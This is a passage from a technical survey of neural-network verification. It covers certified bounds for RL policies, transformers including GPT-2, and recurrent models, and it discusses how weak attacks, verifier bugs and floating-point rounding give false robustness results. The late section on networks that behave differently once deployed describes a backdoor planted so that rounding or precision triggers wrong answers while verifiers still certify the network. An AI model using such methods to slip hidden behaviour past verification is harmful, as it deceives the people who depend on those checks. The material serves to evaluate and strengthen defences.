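Corsi and colleagues also tracked unsafe regions during training on their grid task and found that the regions moved unpredictably. More training may therefore remove one fault and introduce another. This is a reason to check every candidate copy instead of assuming that a property proved earlier still holds.

### How many collisions an attack found

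Amir and colleagues repeated the collision checks with the basic iterative method, an attack similar to PGD but without a random start. The attack took 40 steps of size 0.01 from the centre of each input region and used the same slack as the verifier.

| Training algorithm | Collision violations found by the verifier | Found by the attack | Share found by the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 765 | 405 | 53 |
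| Reinforce | 761 | 671 | 88 |
| PPO | 600 | 345 | 58 |
| Total | 2,126 | 1,421 | 67 |

The attack missed a third of the violations, and it missed many more in DDQN policies than in Reinforce policies. The verifier found almost the same number in both, but DDQN policies would look much safer if judged by the attack alone. The attack found no violations in 919 of the 2,340 collision queries, and the verifier proved that only 214 of these, less than a quarter, were free of clear violations.

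But this was a weak attack. Forty steps of 0.01 can move an input by at most 0.4, and the angle to the target started at 0.5, so the attack could never test angles below 0.1 or above 0.9. For most of the laser beams, it could reach the far ends of the range only if all 40 steps went in the same direction. On networks with nine inputs and 32 hidden neurons, thousands of random restarts would take very little computation and would probably find many of the 705 missed violations, though Amir and colleagues did not test this.

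Another experiment suggests that stronger attacks would narrow the gap but might not close it. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) selected policies on the assumption that good ones make similar decisions in unfamiliar conditions. For each pair of policies, they computed the largest possible disagreement over a region of inputs, then repeatedly removed the policies that disagreed most with the others. In one task, controlling how fast a computer sends data over a network, nine of the 16 policies performed badly under heavy congestion, and selection with a complete verifier removed all nine.

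They then replaced the verifier with attacks. A single-step attack found the same maximum disagreement as the verifier for 70 of the 120 pairs, and iterative PGD did so for 104. With either attack, two of their three rules for removing policies still left only good ones, but the third kept a bad policy. On Cartpole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the search also had to satisfy conditions on the networks' outputs. There a modified PGD attack matched the verifier on only 56 of 120 pairs, and all three rules kept at least one bad policy.

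These attacks also started from the centre of the region, so random restarts might have improved them. Their task was harder than checking for collisions, because they had to find the exact maximum disagreement instead of just one bad input. For a network as small as the Turtlebot's, a well-designed attack might well find nearly every collision fault, but it could not prove that there was no clear violation, as the verifier did in 214 cases.

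### Returning failures to training

Once an engineer knows where a policy fails, it makes sense to train it more in those situations. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this for situations where the policy collided during training.

1. When the robot collides, take the state just before the collision and draw a small box around it.
2. Merge the box with an earlier one if the two are similar.
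3. Start the next episode inside one of these boxes with probability ε, and at an ordinary random starting point otherwise.
4. Gradually lower ε as training continues.

These failures come from the simulator. Marzari, Liu and colleagues use a verifier only after training, to measure what share of a box still leads the finished policy to collide. They tested four training algorithms on a robot navigation task, using three boxes and averaging over 50 runs per algorithm. The unsafe share was lower with ε-retrain in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In the third box, for example, it fell from 0.59% to 0.22% for PPO but rose from 0.8% to 1% for TRPO, an older, related algorithm. The boxes came from ε-retrain's training runs, so the comparison may favour policies trained in them or in similar places.

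In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) verify a policy during training. They train it on a small set of simulated scenarios, then test it on new random ones drawn from a region of starting states. If the policy breaks a safety limit or performs worse than guaranteed, they add the failed scenarios to the training set and continue training. If it passes, they enlarge the region and repeat.

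Their test requires 99% confidence that a policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios. A policy that failed in exactly 1% of scenarios would pass n random tests in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 1% at n = 459. So 459 successes in a row are enough, whatever the size of the network. As with repeated checks in randomised smoothing, many attempts within one training run lower the overall confidence below 99% unless the test corrects for them. The guarantee also covers only random scenarios in the simulator, which, like the random perturbations of Webb and colleagues, could easily miss a rare fault that an attacker would find.

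Curcio and colleagues tested the method on Cartpole and on a four-rotor drone. The largest regions that passed were 6 and 224 times the size of the regions they could certify mathematically with a simple linear controller. They also trained four versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All four reached similar total rewards, so the reward curves again gave little indication of how safe each policy was. In the smaller, mathematically certified regions, these policies broke safety limits in 2.6% to 13.7% of Cartpole scenarios and 5.3% to 47.6% of drone scenarios. The version with the highest rate had been trained with explicit safety constraints.

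The size of the verified region could serve as a training curve. Policies from the first stage, with the smallest region, failed to complete a course in a detailed drone simulator, while those from the final stage completed it and also flew a real drone. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger region indicates a policy that is closer to being ready for use. But the final policies had also trained for longer, which could explain part of the improvement. The procedure took 2.5 hours for Cartpole and 14 hours for the drone on 1,000 processor cores, compared with about 4 and 10 hours on a single core for the standard algorithms. Curcio and colleagues attribute the heavy computation to their training method, which needs many more simulated runs than ordinary reinforcement learning.

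### Verifying larger policies in 2026

Sampling can also speed up the measurement of unsafe regions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares several methods. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. A sampling method called RF-ProVe covered 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. On a harder task, in which one aircraft joins another in formation, RF-ProVe covered 90% in 66 seconds, while a sound approximate method covered 79% in 656 seconds. At these speeds, an engineer could plot the share of unsafe inputs throughout training, though the result would be an estimate rather than a proof.

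Most of the methods in the survey check one decision at a time. That was enough for the Turtlebot's collision properties, because an obstacle 18 cm away leaves time for only one or two moves. Over longer periods, small errors can add up to an accident even if each decision is robust. Checking for this requires a model of how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues report in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) that methods which propagate sets of possible states through such a model have mostly worked only on small simulated systems, such as drones and simplified cars. They expect researchers to accept weaker, probabilistic guarantees in order to handle larger policies.

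Policies with memory are harder still to verify, because a recurrent network's action depends on an internal state built up from everything the robot has observed so far. Verification therefore requires determining which internal states can occur. If it includes states that can't, it may report faults that could never happen. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini list this as an open problem, along with verifying transformers, whose attention layers, unlike ReLU networks, are not piecewise linear.

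## Certified bounds for text and sequence models

Researchers have computed bounds for transformers with up to 355 million parameters, but only for changes much smaller than replacing one word. Small text classifiers can be certified against synonym substitution if they are trained for it. However, a classifier can have good certified accuracy on short documents and almost none on long ones.

### What counts as a small change to a text

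A word can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel can by one step out of 255. But language models turn each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers, so an engineer can allow any change to the embeddings within a radius ε. The usual verifiers then work as they do for images. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, warn that there may be few meaningful words within that radius, or none except the original. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, checked a radius of 0.01 that they had used for models reading text byte by byte. They found that it was about 200 times smaller than the distance between any two bytes' embeddings, so a certificate at that radius covers no actual edit to the text.

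The main alternative is a finite set of substitutions. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) define S(wᵢ) as the k words nearest to wᵢ within a set distance in embedding space. The attacker may then choose any sentence in

S_adv(x) = { (w₁′, …, w_N′) : each wᵢ′ is wᵢ or a word in S(wᵢ) }

With eight substitutes for each of 20 words, this set has 9²⁰ sentences, about 10¹⁹. A verifier can cover them all at once by enclosing each word's embedding and those of its substitutes in a box, then propagating the boxes with IBP. The boxes also contain many points that are not words, which loosens the bounds. Nearby words are not always interchangeable. In an example from *CluCERT* (2025), replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" changes a language model's judgement of a sentence's sentiment.

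Neither kind of set covers a rewritten prompt, because rewording adds, removes and reorders words, so the new embeddings may be far from the old ones at almost every position. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, go a little further by bounding a small transformer's attention over all blends of five paraphrases of equal length. That set is up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual ball, but a sixth paraphrase could still fall outside it.

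### Why attention loosens the bounds

Most layers in the image networks above multiply uncertain values by fixed weights, but attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens, multiplies uncertain values by each other. The model computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. A change to the input can change both factors in every product.

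CROWN needs a linear bound on each product. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, a standard choice is

xy ≥ l_y · x + l_x · y − l_x · l_y

When x and y both range from −1 to 1, this bound is too low by 1 on average and by 4 when both equal 1. In general, the average gap is the product of the two ranges' half-widths, so doubling the width of both ranges quadruples it. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that no linear bound has a smaller average gap. Each score is a sum of many products like xy.

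A similar bound using the upper ends of the ranges has the same average gap, and so does any blend of the two. Huang et al. and Liu et al. both optimise the blend for each product, much as α,β-CROWN optimises its slopes. Huang et al. report proving 85% of the cases that existing methods could not. For sentiment classifiers with one layer, Liu et al. certified about the same radii as the standard method, but with six layers they certified radii up to 3.6 times as large. The benefit grows with depth because loose bounds in one layer widen the ranges entering the next. The optimisation is also much slower, taking an average of 974 seconds to find the largest certified radius for a change to one word with six layers, compared with 11 seconds for the standard method.

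Attention then applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Because softmax uses exponentials, moderate uncertainty in the scores can leave the weights almost unknown. If two tokens have equal scores and each score may move up or down by as much as 1, either token's weight can be from 0.12 to 0.88. If each score may move by as much as 3, the range is 0.002 to 0.998.

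Bounding the weights separately also allows combinations that cannot occur. Zhang, Huang and colleagues give an example with three tokens:

| Token | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 |

From these ranges alone, the verifier cannot prove that A gets the most weight, because B might get as much. But the weights must add up to 1, and the lowest values in the ranges already do, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

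### How errors build up over a long context

Recurrent and state-space models process one token at a time and summarise the tokens so far in a state of fixed size. Any looseness in the bounds on that state carries over to the next token. Xie and Alanwar investigated when interval bounds remain useful despite this, over contexts of any length. They trained two-layer models of width 64 to classify film reviews of up to 512 words, sometimes preceded by neutral licence text, and wrote down their predictions before each main experiment.

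In the simplest case, each number in the state follows

hₜ = a · hₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where uₜ comes from the current token and a, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the model forgets. If each token adds uncertainty r, the interval's half-width settles at r/(1 − a). With a = 0.9, that is ten times the uncertainty from one token, however long the text. Mamba, a well-known state-space model, updates its state this way, except that a also depends on the token. So do the simpler minGRU-type and S4D-type models in the study, though a is fixed in the S4D-type.

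IBP still loses precision within each step. For ordinarily trained models of these three types, it overestimated the effect of tiny perturbations by a factor of about 500 to 178,000. As predicted, this factor did not build up with length, and at 4,096 tokens of context it was 0.69 to 1.06 times its value at 256 tokens.

Some state-space models use complex numbers, which rotate the state at every step. If the state is bounded by a box, each rotated box must be enclosed in a larger upright one, and the enlargement compounds. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, each step rotates the state by 45° and shrinks it by 15%, but the sides of the box grow by 20%. With inputs between −ε and ε, the box has a half-width of about 200 million ε after 100 steps, although the true state stays within 4.7ε of zero. Disks avoid this enlargement because rotation does not change their shape. On two trained models,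 the box bounds overflowed for almost every document after 1,024 tokens of context. Disk bounds certified 89% and 93.5% of documents even with an infinitely long repeated context, though only at a radius of 10⁻⁸. Xie and Alanwar had also predicted this contrast.

LSTMs and GRUs, two older recurrent designs, control forgetting with gates that depend on the state, so they multiply uncertain values much as attention does. Xie and Alanwar tested how far back the bounds remained useful by perturbing a single token and measuring the largest radius they could certify. The zonotopes in the table are shapes that track up to 2,048 shared sources of uncertainty.

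| Model | Bound | Certified radius, compared with changing the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Boxes | 10 to 18 times as large at 1,024 tokens |
| S4D-type | Boxes | 24 to 58 times as large at 1,024 tokens |
| LSTM and GRU | Boxes | At most 0.012% within 16 tokens, zero from 128 tokens |
| GRU | Zonotopes | At least 10% up to 128 tokens, for most documents |
| LSTM | Zonotopes | At least 10% up to 512 tokens, for most documents |
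| LSTM and GRU | CROWN | At least 10% at 64 tokens, the longest distance tested |

The radius grows with distance for Mamba and the S4D-type model because distant tokens matter less to the answer. The bounds themselves cause the collapse of boxes for LSTMs and GRUs, since the typical network's real response to a small change faded over time. CROWN avoided the collapse, as Xie and Alanwar had predicted. They had also expected zonotopes to keep 10% of the radius at 1,024 tokens for at least 80% of documents, but zonotopes did so for no GRU documents and for 14% to 58.5% of LSTM documents, depending on the training run.

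A CROWN bound for an LSTM or GRU took 160 to 181 seconds per document on four processor threads, so checking 1,000 documents would take about two days. For the Mamba, minGRU-type and S4D-type models, an interval certificate covering any number of repetitions of a context passage took 0.1 to 0.65 seconds per document on one thread. Checking 1,000 documents would take 2 to 11 minutes, which is practical after every epoch.

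### A certified score that misses long contexts

After ordinary training, none of the recurrent or state-space models had any certified accuracy under synonym substitution, although 45% to 63% of test reviews survived an attack. Xie and Alanwar then trained models with IBP on single reviews, allowing up to eight substitutes per word. The table shows averages over three runs. In the last column, a 1,024-token passage repeats endlessly before each review.

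| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified, review alone (%) | Certified after 4,096 tokens (%) | Certified, infinite context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 61.7 | 47.6 | 18.0 | 3.8 |
| minGRU-type | 67.6 | 52.3 | 22.7 | 1.5 |
| S4D-type | 64.2 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 39.8 |
| GRU | 47.4 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Bag of words | 83.4 | 59.7 | 36.8 | Not applicable |

The GRU had the best certified accuracy on long contexts only because it made the same prediction for every review. When the input was only the review, the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, did best on both measures.

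Mamba and the minGRU-type model lost their certificates because training lowered the certified loss without making the models robust over long contexts. Both designs scale down whatever a token adds to the state by roughly 1 − a, so a part of the state that forgets slowly also fills slowly. For example, if a part takes about 100,000 tokens to forget and its uncertainty would eventually reach 1, that uncertainty is only 0.005 after a 512-token review and barely affects the certified loss.

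IBP training produced many such slow parts. In the most affected layer, up to 30% of Mamba's state and up to 61% of the minGRU-type model's took more than 4,096 tokens to forget, compared with none after ordinary training. When Xie and Alanwar limited the uncertainty in the slow parts to what one 1,024-token passage would produce, they recovered 92% of the certificates that Mamba had lost through wide bounds, and 71% for the minGRU-type model. The altered bounds no longer certify anything, so this was only a diagnosis. The S4D-type model's inputs are not scaled down in this way, and it kept nearly all its certificates.

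Tracking certified accuracy on training-length documents would not have revealed this failure. The training experiments missed four of the five criteria Xie and Alanwar had set for them, including a target of 60% certified and 78% ordinary accuracy for Mamba. Their main predictions about the slow parts held, but two narrower predictions each failed on one training run.

A second study used a gentler training schedule, added a loss covering any number of repetitions of the context, and limited the model's memory to about 512 tokens. The minGRU-type model reached 83.7% ordinary accuracy and 72.2% certified accuracy for every number of repetitions. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates, but its ordinary accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs. With the gentler schedule alone, Mamba kept 78.5% of its certificates for an infinite context, so the original schedule had caused part of the collapse.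 Limiting memory also makes certification easier in an unhelpful way, because the memory-limited models retained no detectable trace of the review after 4,096 more tokens.

### The largest transformers with certified bounds

Two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, seem to be the largest transformers for which bounds appeared in 2025 or 2026. Zhang, Huang and colleagues approximate the layers before the one of interest by a linear function around the input, then add a bound on the approximation error. The table gives the share of cases in which they report that no perturbation changes the model's answer or the token that receives the most attention. This share differs from certified accuracy because it can include cases where the model's answer is wrong. The attack column gives an upper bound on the share, based on random samples and PGD.

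| Model | Parameters | What must stay the same | Radius ε | Certified (%) | Stable under attack (%) | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | About 4 million | Sentiment | 0.002 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Next token, among the top 20 | 0.002 | 90.0 | 90.0 | About 18 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Most-attended token, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2 | 72.7 | About 5 |
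| GPT-2 | 124 million | Most-attended token, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9 | 78.1 | About 22 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Most-attended token, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 90.9 | About 2,700 |

The 90% figure for GPT-2's next token covers only the 20 most likely candidates. Over the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it drops to 40%. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also estimate that the perturbation radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token, so replacing even one token would move the input far outside the ball. The second-layer tests used inputs of only eight tokens.

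Most of these results are not deterministic proofs either. Beyond the first layer, Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimate the approximation error from sampled points and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a sample can miss the worst point. They also derive a proven error bound, but on a small four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate, so using it would probably eliminate many certificates. Only the first-layer result for GPT-2 avoids this estimate. Liu and colleagues prove deterministic bounds for complete models, but only up to the size of six-layer classifiers and TinyBERT, a four-layer model with about 14 million parameters.

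Larger models also run into memory limits. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that standard implementations of IBP and CROWN must hold their matrices on a single GPU, and it adapts methods from large-scale training to spread the matrices over several. Other researchers accept probabilistic guarantees instead. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) studies randomised smoothing for text, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the chance of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt.

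No published work appears to have tracked robustness certificates while training or fine-tuning a language model, or used them to choose a checkpoint. The closest work is *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), which limits the Lipschitz constant throughout training. A 145-million-parameter transformer with a constant below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline raised the bound on the constant to 10²⁶⁴, which would make any certified radius effectively zero.

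## When attacks and certificates have given wrong answers

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, sometimes by enough to rank two networks in the wrong order. A sound verifier can only err by making a network look less robust than it is, but verifiers can have bugs and rounding errors, and some have certified inputs with known counterexamples. For an engineer monitoring a training run, weak attacks are the greater danger, because most of the known rounding failures require an input or a network built to cause them.

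### Gradient masking

PGD works only if the gradient leads towards higher loss. In a network with gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them.

It can arise very easily. At the input (0.5, 0.5), the two-input network from the earlier sections has a margin of 0.5, and an attacker with ε = 0.3 can change its answer. Multiplying both scores by 1,000 changes none of the network's answers, so its robustness stays the same. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor

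1/(1 + exp(m))

where m is the margin, now 500. The factor is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. A PGD attack that starts from the unmodified input never moves, and attack accuracy counts the input as robust.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were reported to resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table gives an example of each cause of masking identified in the paper, with accuracy under the original attack and under the new one.

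| What spoils the gradient | Defence | How the new attack avoids it | Original attack (%) | New attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step with no useful derivative | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Uses a smooth substitute for the step in the backward pass | 80 | 30 |
| Randomness | Random resizing and padding of the image | Averages the gradient over many random draws | 32.8 | 0 |
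| A very long computation | PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | Uses a simple substitute for the cleaning in the backward pass | 46 | 9 |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves this code unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The new attack keeps the real encoding in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth ramp in the backward pass. The attack reduced accuracy to 30%, while ordinary adversarial training gave about 50% at the same radius. An engineer who used the original attack to compare the two networks would have chosen the less robust one.

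Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack that uses no gradients succeeds more often than one that does.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Increasing ε does not increase the success rate.

An engineer can check most items on this list with a few hundred images. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases of masking.

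Gradient attacks can also become misleading during training, even when nobody designed the network to defeat them. In Pan's FGSM runs, a monitor based on a 3-step attack would have shown catastrophic overfitting as a sudden improvement in robustness.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Researchers often tested defences with a single, poorly tuned attack. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020), which combines four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four.

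1. An improved PGD starts with a step of 2ε. When progress stalls, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
2. The same method runs again with a different loss, aiming at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
4. Square Attack tries random changes and uses no gradients.

The loss in the second attack is a version of

−(z_y − highest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

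where z_y is the correct class's score and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the trick that stopped PGD in the two-input example no longer works. One CIFAR-10 network had 79.67% accuracy under the first attack alone and 40.22% under all four. Another had 89.48% and 0%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy was lower than published for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. AutoAttack also reversed the order of two CIFAR-10 networks, lowering one from a published 68.7% to 36.45% and the other from 62.5% to 59.53%.

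The drops were much smaller for plain adversarial training. Accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% for the network from Mądry and colleagues, and from 46.06% to 43.21% for the fast-trained one from Wong and colleagues. If PGD overstates accuracy by about three points throughout a run, it still ranks the checkpoints correctly. Comparing different defences is riskier, as is adding a new component to the network partway through a project.

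AutoAttack is too slow to run after every epoch. An image that withstands all four of its attacks takes at least 8,800 passes, about 400 times as many as 10-step PGD. It makes more sense to run AutoAttack on the few checkpoints that PGD ranks highest. Running it on one or two earlier checkpoints as well would check whether the gap between PGD's and AutoAttack's results is stable.

AutoAttack's settings are fixed in advance. Athalye and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. They used such attacks on the ICLR defences. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. It still catches failures that a single fixed attack misses. In 2025, it showed that the network from Brooks and colleagues, which scored well under improved PGD, had almost no robustness. But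 passing AutoAttack does not prove that a network is robust, and a designer can deliberately build networks that defeat it.

### Counterexamples hidden from attacks

When a verifier certifies an input and no attack breaks it, there is usually no way to tell whether the certificate is correct. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *SoundnessBench* by testing verifiers on networks with errors planted at known positions.

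The experiment used 26 small networks trained on random data with 10 to 75 input values and two classes. For each network, ten inputs were selected, along with a point near the edge of each input's perturbation ball. The network was trained to misclassify these points by a small margin and to resist PGD everywhere else. The small margin matters because attacks find confident mistakes more easily.

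They then searched for errors with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from an input for which the network gave the correct answer, inside balls of radius 0.5 and 0.2. Mądry and colleagues had conceded that PGD might miss isolated points like these. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce so many of them, but accuracy under attack cannot rule them out.

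A sound verifier should certify none of the 206 inputs, but three of the four that Zhou and colleagues tested certified at least one. For verifiers with two settings, the table gives the worse result.

| Verifier | Planted cases it could handle | False certificates | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 206 | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 206 | 10 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | Tanh neurons, vision transformers |
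| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | None |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | None |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a library for computing bounds, auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its average, and the library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. When it didn't, the library computed wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with an external solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

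This kind of bug would be hard to notice on a training curve. It would affect every checkpoint of a network with that layer, so the curve could look normal but be too high, and a comparison between architectures would favour the affected one. If an engineer runs both a verifier and an attack, any image that is certified but successfully attacked reveals a bug, and checking for such images takes no extra passes through the network. But this check misses wrong certificates when the attack fails to find a counterexample.

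Running the benchmark itself is a stronger test. With Zhou and colleagues' limit of 100 seconds per case, the 206 planted cases take less than six hours, so an engineer could repeat the test whenever the verifier changes. The annual verification competition also uses versions of the benchmark, with a residual network added in 2026 (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025; *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Some verifiers also produce a proof that a separate program can check, but Zhou and colleagues note that this approach works only with a specific underlying verifier.

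### Proofs that fail in floating point

Even a verifier without bugs may prove something slightly different from what the engineer needs. Its proof usually applies to a network computed with real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Rounding errors are normally tiny, but they can change the answer when the margin is close to zero.

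Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases using MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

1. Take an image that the verifier certifies, and darken it until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find a point in the ball where the margin is almost zero.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel around that point until the running network gives a wrong answer.

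They tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing the same convolutions, or 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, they found a misclassified input inside a ball that MIPVerify had certified as safe. Winograd, the fastest and least precise convolution method, accounted for 32 of the 82.

These failures would hardly affect a training curve. Certified accuracy would shift by one percentage point only if 10 out of 1,000 images had a worst-case margin within rounding error of zero, and Jia and Rinard had to darken their images very precisely to get that close. Incomplete verifiers' loose bounds also give them some protection against these failures. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones.

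That protection disappears if the attacker can design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron that is never active in exact arithmetic, and set the rival class's score to 10⁻⁷. CROWN certified the network's answer, but when the network ran, rounding errors could push the neuron's output above 10⁻⁷ and change the answer. The attack worked with all five convolution methods.

Randomised smoothing counts the votes of the network as it runs, so it needs no bounds on the network's internal arithmetic. But its radius formula assumes exact Gaussian noise. A computer can generate only finitely many noise values, and it rounds again when adding them to the pixels, so the proof does not strictly apply to the running classifier. For an ordinary network, the effect on the votes is probably far smaller than the sampling error. Cullen and colleagues point to a warning from differential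 privacy, which also relies on added noise, in its case to protect personal data. Researchers in that field have developed attacks based on floating-point errors.

### Networks that behave differently once deployed

Some verifiers allow for rounding by widening every bound slightly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this does not guarantee anything about the deployed network. The widened bounds contain the exact result, but the deployed network's result can lie outside them because it depends on the number format and the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

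Szász and colleagues added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, to an MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had trained for certification. Its triggers are neurons whose output depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and when a trigger fires, the network changes its answers. For example, a neuron that adds 512 ones, then 16,777,216, then −16,777,216 in single precision gives 512. If the hardware starts with 16,777,216 instead, each 1 is lost to rounding as it is added, and the result is 0.

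One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another version's accuracy depended on the batch size. In PyTorch on a GPU, it classified 0.11% of images correctly with a batch size of one and 98.11% with a batch size of ten.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 test images. All of them detected the backdoor in the batch-size network. None reliably detected the backdoor triggered by precision or the hardest of those triggered by the order of addition, which resembles the example above. That last backdoor never fired in the eight software and hardware settings they tried, but it could in others.

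An attacker has to plant a backdoor like this, so it threatens people who download a network more than people who monitor their own training. Measuring ordinary accuracy on the deployment hardware would have exposed the precision backdoor, but it might miss a subtler one that affects only a few inputs.

Changing the number format can also invalidate certificates for a network built in good faith. The bfloat16 format, common in AI hardware, can represent numbers between 4 and 8 only in steps of 1/32, or about 0.03. If a certificate proves a margin of 0.01 between two scores near 5, rounding may make the scores equal. An engineer who plans to deploy in bfloat16 should measure accuracy and run attacks in that format, and treat small certified margins with caution.

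Jia and Rinard and Szász and colleagues discuss several remedies.

| Remedy | Protection | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a slightly larger radius | A safety margin, but no guarantee | Almost no extra computation |
| Round every bound outwards | Covers the deployed result if the verifier follows the same order of operations and precision | The hardware must behave predictably, and every change of implementation needs a new analysis |
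| Use exact fractions throughout | Removes rounding from the proof | Probably too slow, and the deployed network must also compute exactly |
| Restrict the network to coarse, fixed steps | Can remove rounding differences entirely | Researchers know less about training and verifying such networks |

The first is usually enough for a training curve, because a few wrongly certified images hardly change the ranking of checkpoints. A safety guarantee for a deployed system needs one of the others.

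### Auditing with mislabelled training images

In all these failures, a check gives the wrong answer for a given input. Jung and Szyller (2026) argue in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that average accuracy under attack can also hide how weak a network is on its most vulnerable inputs. They borrow the idea of canaries, which are specially prepared training examples, from privacy research.

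They first train a reference network and estimate how low an attacker could push each training image's margin:

m(x) − ε · (sum of the absolute values of the margin's gradient)

The estimate treats the margin as a linear function of the pixels. The 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest estimates, 1% of the training set, serve as canaries, and each is given the label of its highest-scoring wrong class. After adversarial training with these labels, a 20-step PGD attack is run on the canaries that the network has learned to misclassify, to try to restore the original answer.

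The attack restored it for 91.10% of these canaries at ε = 8/255. An ordinary attack succeeded on only 36.82% of the test images that the same network had classified correctly. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation largely misses these failures, but the two rates measure different things.

| | Ordinary attack success | Canary recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Correctly classified test images | Training images chosen for their low estimated margins |
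| Answer before the attack | Correct | The planted wrong label |
| Goal of the attack | A wrong answer | The original, correct answer |
| Success rate (%) | 36.82 | 91.10 |

The canary attack undoes a mistake that the network learned from a false label. A small perturbation is often enough because the image still looks like its original class, which the network has learned to recognise from thousands of correctly labelled images. The recovery rate also excludes the third of the canaries whose planted label the network never learned.

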